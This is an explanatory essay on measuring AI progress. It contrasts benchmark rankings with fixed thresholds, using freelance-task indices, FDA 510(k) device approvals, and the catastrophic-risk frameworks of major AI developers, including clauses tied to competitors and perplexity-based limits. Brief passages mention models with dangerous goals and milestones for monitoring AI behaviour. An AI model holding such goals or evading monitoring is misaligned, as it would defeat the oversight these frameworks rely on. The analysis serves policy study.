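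But this conversion helps an employer only if longer jobs are harder for AI. In July 2026, that turned out not to be true of freelance work on the Remote Labor Index, where AI was no less likely to complete projects that had taken professionals longer. If a model completes 16 percent of projects whatever their length, it has no 50 percent horizon, because there is no length at which it completes half of them.

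Length may matter less in freelance work because the projects need different skills. Cleaning up a long recording can take a person many hours of routine work, but audio editing is one of agents' strongest skills. Designing a ring may take less time but require 3D software skills that agents lack. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, but that effect may be small compared with the difference between audio and 3D design. Each project's time also comes from only one professional, so differences in how fast people work could hide a weak relationship between length and agents' success.

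This result means that an architect's client cannot use a horizon measured on software tasks to decide which projects to hand over. It doesn't refute METR's findings on software, where length does predict success.

### Do benchmark scores have units?

Critics object that most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so a graph may bend upwards or flatten only because of the choice of tasks. This is a problem even for people who care only about the pace of progress. Suppose AI improves by exactly one level a year for five years, and each year's best model solves every task up to its level. Two benchmarks have 100 tasks each. The first has 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 tasks at levels 1 to 5, and the second has the same numbers in reverse. Progress would appear to speed up on the first benchmark and slow down on the second.

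| Year | Score on the first benchmark | Score on the second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 15 | 70 |
| 3 | 30 | 85 |
| 4 | 50 | 95 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Progress seems to speed up on the first benchmark and slow down on the second, although the same five models were tested on both. Changing the tasks changes the size of every gain but leaves the models in the same order, whereas in Miller's weather example a change of vocabulary could reverse the order of two forecasts.

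The Epoch index corrects for some of this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch calls the scale linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is as impressive at 140 as at 100. But this depends on the curve that Epoch chose. Suppose we replace each ability C with a strength S = 2^(C/5), and each difficulty D with T = 2^(D/5). The expected score becomes

S^k / (S^k + T^k), where k = 5α / ln 2

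This formula predicts the same benchmark scores as the original, but a steady gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's scale becomes sevenfold growth in S each year. The benchmark results therefore cannot show whether AI is improving steadily or exponentially.

The objection applies to one of Epoch AI's own findings. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In Epoch's data from before the Bayesian revision, record-setting models scored from 126 to 138 without reasoning and from 137 to 162 with it, so the two trends cover almost separate parts of the scale. Concluding that progress more than doubled in speed requires assuming that a point above 137 represents as much progress as a point below it.

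Some evidence in the same data does not depend on that assumption. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released two months later, scored 137.6. Their margins of error do not overlap. This shows that o1 did better, regardless of how much improvement a point represents, but it does not show that progress sped up by any particular amount.

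Changing the tests can even make progress look like decline. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several tests into one score. Its top score fell when the company added harder tests, although models were improving. In an invented example of how this happens, an index averages four tests, and its second version replaces tests A and B with the harder E and F.

| Test | In which version? | Older model | Newer model |
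|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 90 | 96 |
| B | first | 90 | 94 |
| C | both | 60 | 70 |
| D | both | 60 | 70 |
| E | second | 20 | 30 |
| F | second | 20 | 30 |

The older model scores 75 on the first version, and the newer one scores 50 on the second. A chart of the published scores would show a 25-point drop, although the newer model does better on all six tests.

### Time, money and unchanged tests

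One answer is to measure progress in units people already understand, such as METR's hours or the dollar value of the projects an agent completes on the Remote Labor Index. An hour or a dollar is the same size at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and both measures have a true zero. But the totals depend on which tasks the testers chose. If the Remote Labor Index had included more audio work and less 3D design, the agents would have earned more without being any better.

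Measuring the gap between models in calendar time avoids the need for a unit of ability. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index in August 2025. Epoch AI's data show that the first model from a Chinese company to pass that score was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, in April 2026. On this measure, the Chinese companies were eight months behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that figure, because it depends on which models scored higher than GPT-5 and when they came out. Measurement error could change it, though, since GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5's score by less than a point. The figure also measures a delay rather than a level, so it doesn't show what either model can do.

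In the invented index, keeping some tests unchanged between versions solves the problem. Tests C and D are in both versions, and the newer model scores 70 on them, compared with 60 for the older one. The index's designers could also run the older model on the second version, where it would score 40, compared with 50 for the newer model. The Epoch index uses overlapping results in a similar way. When Epoch adds a hard benchmark, low scores on it mainly raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty, whereas in a plain average they would lower every model's score.

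Unchanged tests become less useful, however, as their answers leak into training data or the best models approach full marks. The designers then have to link the old version to the new one through other tests, and each link adds some error. A comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may depend on several such links, because few tests are useful for both.

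## Which decisions need a ranking, and which need a threshold?

A ranking is enough for someone who will use one of the systems whatever the results, as researchers comparing training methods usually will. Someone who could also decide to use none of them, as buyers and regulators usually can, needs a threshold because the best system may still be worse than doing without.

### Improving a system and approving it

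In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a familiar argument. A policy researcher says that benchmarks are broken, because a score on a test such as MMLU shows almost nothing about whether a model is fit for a real setting. A machine learning researcher replies that benchmarks have guided a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right. A benchmark can be a good compass, showing which of two methods is better, and still be a bad certificate, because its scores don't show whether either is ready for use. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, all the models lost accuracy but kept their order.

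In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven named these two uses formative and summative evaluation. Formative evaluation helps people improve something they are still working on, while summative evaluation comes at the end and judges whether it works. In Robert Stake's illustration, a cook tasting the soup is doing the first and the guests tasting it are doing the second. The cook may only need to know whether more salt would help, but the guests need the soup to be good.

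Koyejo also points out that the mistakes harm different people. If a development team misreads a benchmark, it wastes a training run pursuing a gain that doesn't exist, but the team chose that risk. If someone wrongly approves a system, the harm falls mostly on users or patients who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before it commits itself. Regulators need the strongest evidence, but they often can't experiment in that way, and the companies they regulate have a reason to train their systems to pass whatever test is written into the rules.

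Developers and outside buyers can each need either a ranking or a threshold. A developer sometimes needs a threshold, for example to decide whether to abandon an approach. The programmers who competed for the Loebner Prize learned each year which chatbot was best, but not whether their methods would ever produce one that could pass as human. An outside buyer may need only a ranking if other evidence has already shown that every product on the list is good enough.

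### What practitioners do with benchmarks

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks at work. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Koyejo co-wrote the paper, so it shows where his argument came from but isn't independent support for it.

All 19 participants used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers often treated a higher score as a success in itself, and one said an academic paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy jobs also asked whether the better model was good enough, and they usually wanted other evidence before they decided. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. Some participants had built their own tests for a particular use, but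 often found even those inadequate for important decisions.

Low scores had more influence than high ones. A sudden drop could lead a team to look for a bug or end a project, but a high score didn't guarantee a release. This makes sense if a benchmark tests something necessary but not sufficient. A model that fails medical exam questions is unlikely to be much use in a clinic, but one that passes them may still do badly there, as one interviewee had found with multiple-choice tests.

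Speech recognition was an exception. Developers measure it by the share of words a system gets wrong, which is close to what users care about, so interviewees found its benchmarks much more informative. A benchmark can support both kinds of decision if its task is close enough to the real one.

The study has limits. Hardy and colleagues found some of the interviewees through recommendations and social media. The interviews show how people think they make decisions, but not whether those decisions turned out well. They also took place in September 2024, before tests such as the Remote Labor Index measured directly whether a client would accept the work.

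### When the best tool loses money

Suppose a company can buy one of three AI tools, which succeed on 60, 50 and 40 percent of its tasks. Each success earns $100 and each failure costs $200, perhaps because staff have to apologise to a customer and redo the work. The table shows the results for 100 tasks.

| Choice | Earned from successes | Lost to failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent tool | $6,000 | $8,000 | −$2,000 |
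| 50 percent tool | $5,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| 40 percent tool | $4,000 | $12,000 | −$8,000 |
| No tool | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company should buy none of them. If it compares only the three tools, it will choose the best one and lose $2,000. A tool with success rate p breaks even when

100p = 200(1 − p)

so p = 2/3, or about 67 percent. More generally, if a failure costs r times what a success earns, the break-even rate is r/(1 + r).

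| Cost of a failure, compared with the gain from a success | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| half as much | 33% |
| the same | 50% |
| twice as much | 67% |
| 9 times as much | 90% |
| 99 times as much | 99% |

The three tools rank in the same order in every row, but the number worth buying falls from three to none. No benchmark can provide the threshold, because the threshold depends on the buyer's costs.

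Using no tool isn't always worth zero. If the company's staff already make a profit of $50 on each task, a tool has to succeed more than 83 percent of the time to do better. If leaving a task undone costs as much as getting it wrong, doing nothing loses $20,000 on 100 tasks, and even the worst tool is an improvement. A ship's crew with a sick passenger and no doctor may be in that position. Whenever the buyer is free to refuse, the list should include "use none", valued at whatever would happen instead.

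The threshold also depends on how a company uses the tool. Suppose an employee can check each piece of work for $30 and discard all the failures before they do any harm. The 60 percent tool then makes $3,000 on 100 tasks, and any tool that succeeds more than 30 percent of the time is worth using. The ranking can also change if the tools fail in different ways. Without checking, a 50 percent tool whose failures are obvious and cost $50 each makes $2,500, more than a 60 percent tool whose failures cost $200 each.

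A company can run a pilot to test whether a tool meets its threshold, but the result of a small pilot is often wrong. In a pilot of 30 tasks, the 60 percent tool has about a 29 percent chance of succeeding on 20 or more and so appearing to at least break even. With 300 tasks, that chance falls to about 1 percent. The larger pilot would lose about $6,000 on average, so it makes sense only for a company that plans to use the tool on thousands of tasks.

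### Medical devices approved by comparison

A law can also rely on comparison. In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device can usually sell it after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market (the predicate). Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. This route dates from 1976 and is called 510(k) after a section of the law.

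The riskiest devices instead need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence, usually from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety" and noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

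By 2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices. Well over nine in ten had been cleared through 510(k), which compares a new device with a legally marketed one, called a predicate. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger reported in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices they studied had a predicate that used no AI.

Critics worry that small differences can add up, because a device can become the predicate, or point of comparison, for the next one. Suppose a program that reads scans finds 90 percent of tumours, and each successor is 2 percentage points worse, a difference too small for its maker's study to detect. After ten generations, the newest program finds 70 percent, although every comparison seemed to show equivalence. A fixed threshold of 85 percent would have stopped the third successor, at 84 percent, if the study had been large enough to measure the detection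 rate accurately.

The standard example is the DePuy ASR XL, a metal hip implant that the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. DePuy had recalled the implant in 2010, after data from a British registry showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that 510(k) was not a reliable screen for safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it.

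The committee added that it was not suggesting the devices already on sale were unsafe. Defenders of the system argue that a slightly different catheter doesn't justify a new trial, and that a predicate has often been in use for years, which can reveal rare problems that a trial with a few hundred patients would miss. Critics cite a 2011 study by Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, in which 71 percent of 113 devices recalled for serious risks had come through 510(k). But the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year that way and gives premarket approval to only a few dozen new ones, so most recalls would come from 510(k) even if its devices were no more dangerous.

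Comparison works much better when someone has measured the predicate directly. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor, through a separate route for new kinds of device. Its developers had set thresholds before their trial. The program had to detect more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it. It achieved 87 and 91 percent. When the FDA cleared a rival program, EyeArt, in 2020, IDx-DR was the predicate, so EyeArt was judged equivalent to a program whose performance was known. EyeArt's maker had also run its own trial.

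The FDA has also moved partly towards thresholds. Since 2019, it has let makers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria instead of comparing their device with a predicate.

### Fixed thresholds in AI safety policies

The largest AI developers publish policies for managing catastrophic risks, and these policies tie safeguards to what a model can do rather than how it ranks. A ranking doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because every model ranked might be able to, or none might. Publishing a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to change that threshold once it has a product to sell.

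OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added a set called tracked capability levels.

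OpenAI first applied the higher threshold in September 2026, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards, and would have had to do so even if a rival's model had been better at hacking.

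Some of these thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past. A model is at OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help that the tools of 2021 could not. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If each model instead had to be much more helpful than last month's models, a series of small improvements could make AI very dangerous without any model crossing the threshold.

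A written threshold may still be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It has since redefined the threshold more than once. In the July 2026 version, one way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year's improvements in algorithms and computing power are together equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at double the pace would fit in two years' progress, equivalent to 81 times as much.

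### What if rivals are less careful?

The policies also take competitors' actions into account. If another developer releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

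This clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contained a looser condition, that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

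Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Instead, it makes commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two commitments in the table apply to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

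| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

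None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

The argument for such clauses is that a careful developer's pause may not make the world safer. If one company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can do less safety research on the most advanced models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI governance think tank GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how other companies respond.

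The argument against these clauses is that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and the clauses weaken it just then. They also make the least careful company more important. Suppose two developers both follow OpenAI's clause, and their safeguards score 80 and 30 out of 100. The first may drop to 31, provided that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. The second can't lower its safeguards at all, because they are already the weaker ones. The clause therefore prevents the developers from undercutting each other all the way to zero, but it allows the stronger safeguards to fall almost to the level of the weaker ones.

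### Added risk and total risk

These clauses depend on the distinction between total risk and added risk, which the policies call marginal risk. Total risk is the chance of harm with all existing systems in use. A model's added risk is the total risk with that model minus the total risk without it.

Each model's added risk can be zero even when the models' combined risk is high. Suppose three companies each sell a model that could guide an attacker equally well, and the attacker needs only one. The chance of an attack this year is 2 percent if any of the models is available and zero if none is. Withdrawing one model leaves the chance at 2 percent, because the attacker can use another. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, although the three models together create all of it. If the companies release their models one after another, only the first release adds risk, so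 a rule that limits added risk would restrain only the first company.

For a single company, added risk may still be the right measure. If its two rivals will keep selling their models whatever it does, withdrawing its own would deprive users of a useful product without making anyone safer. But this assumes that the rivals' behaviour is fixed. They may be making the same calculation about the first company, in which case all three could agree to stop. A government that can regulate all three should consider total risk, because it can remove the whole 2 percent.

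Anthropic's policy requires it to report both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to that from other companies' models. It must acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if the added risk is small. If added risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make the reasoning visible, but they don't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop.

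### Safer than rivals, or safe?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

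In its policy, which predates the statement, Anthropic says it expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk for the most advanced models the policy covers, but that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". So the company expects a high rank without promising a level of safety, while the statement denies that it has reached a level. Anthropic could have better safeguards than its competitors and still have dangerous models, so evidence for one claim would not refute the other.

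"Safe" is also hard to test until someone says how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry provide a partial standard by describing what a developer should be able to show at each threshold. For automated AI research, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's regular risk reports must discuss whether it has crossed these thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. Critics could therefore judge the company by its own standards, but they would need outside reviewers who can see the evidence it redacts.

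A ranking is useful to a customer who is going to buy a model from one of the leading companies and wants to know which is safest. An engineer deciding whether to work for any of them, or a legislator deciding whether to let them continue, needs a threshold to judge whether the safest is safe enough.

### A limit on how well models predict text

Twelve days after the statement, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would be "evolving", and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one (quoted in Downes, 2026). They suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

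OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed perplexity as a shared measure. A language model reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, the same as a uniform guess among ten tokens. Loss is the log score from weather forecasting with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A model's perplexity on a fixed text doesn't depend on other models, so it can be used to set a threshold. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI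 behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Another advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computing power is that the limit would account for more efficient methods, which can lower a model's perplexity without extra computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

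Developers would have to agree on how to measure loss. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 50. One divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, so their average losses are 2.0 and 2.5 and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. The second looks much worse only because it uses longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but developers would still need to use the same passages and keep them out of the training data.

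Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But loss measures only that stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, so two models could have the same loss even though one is much better at doing research.

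Kaplan writes that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI development would need to mitigate them. A developer just below such a limit could stop improving its pretraining and work on the second stage instead, making its model more capable without changing its loss. This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements.

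Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable models are compared with people, and perplexity doesn't measure that either. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which could do very little useful work. If human-level perplexity were the limit, developers would have passed it years ago. Someone would have to work out what models at each perplexity can do, and the answer would change as reinforcement learning improved.

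A threshold that moves can still stop a developer if the safeguards it requires are specified in advance and someone other than the developer decides whether they are good enough. Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes about online learning, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be true if developers could raise each limit whenever they reached it.
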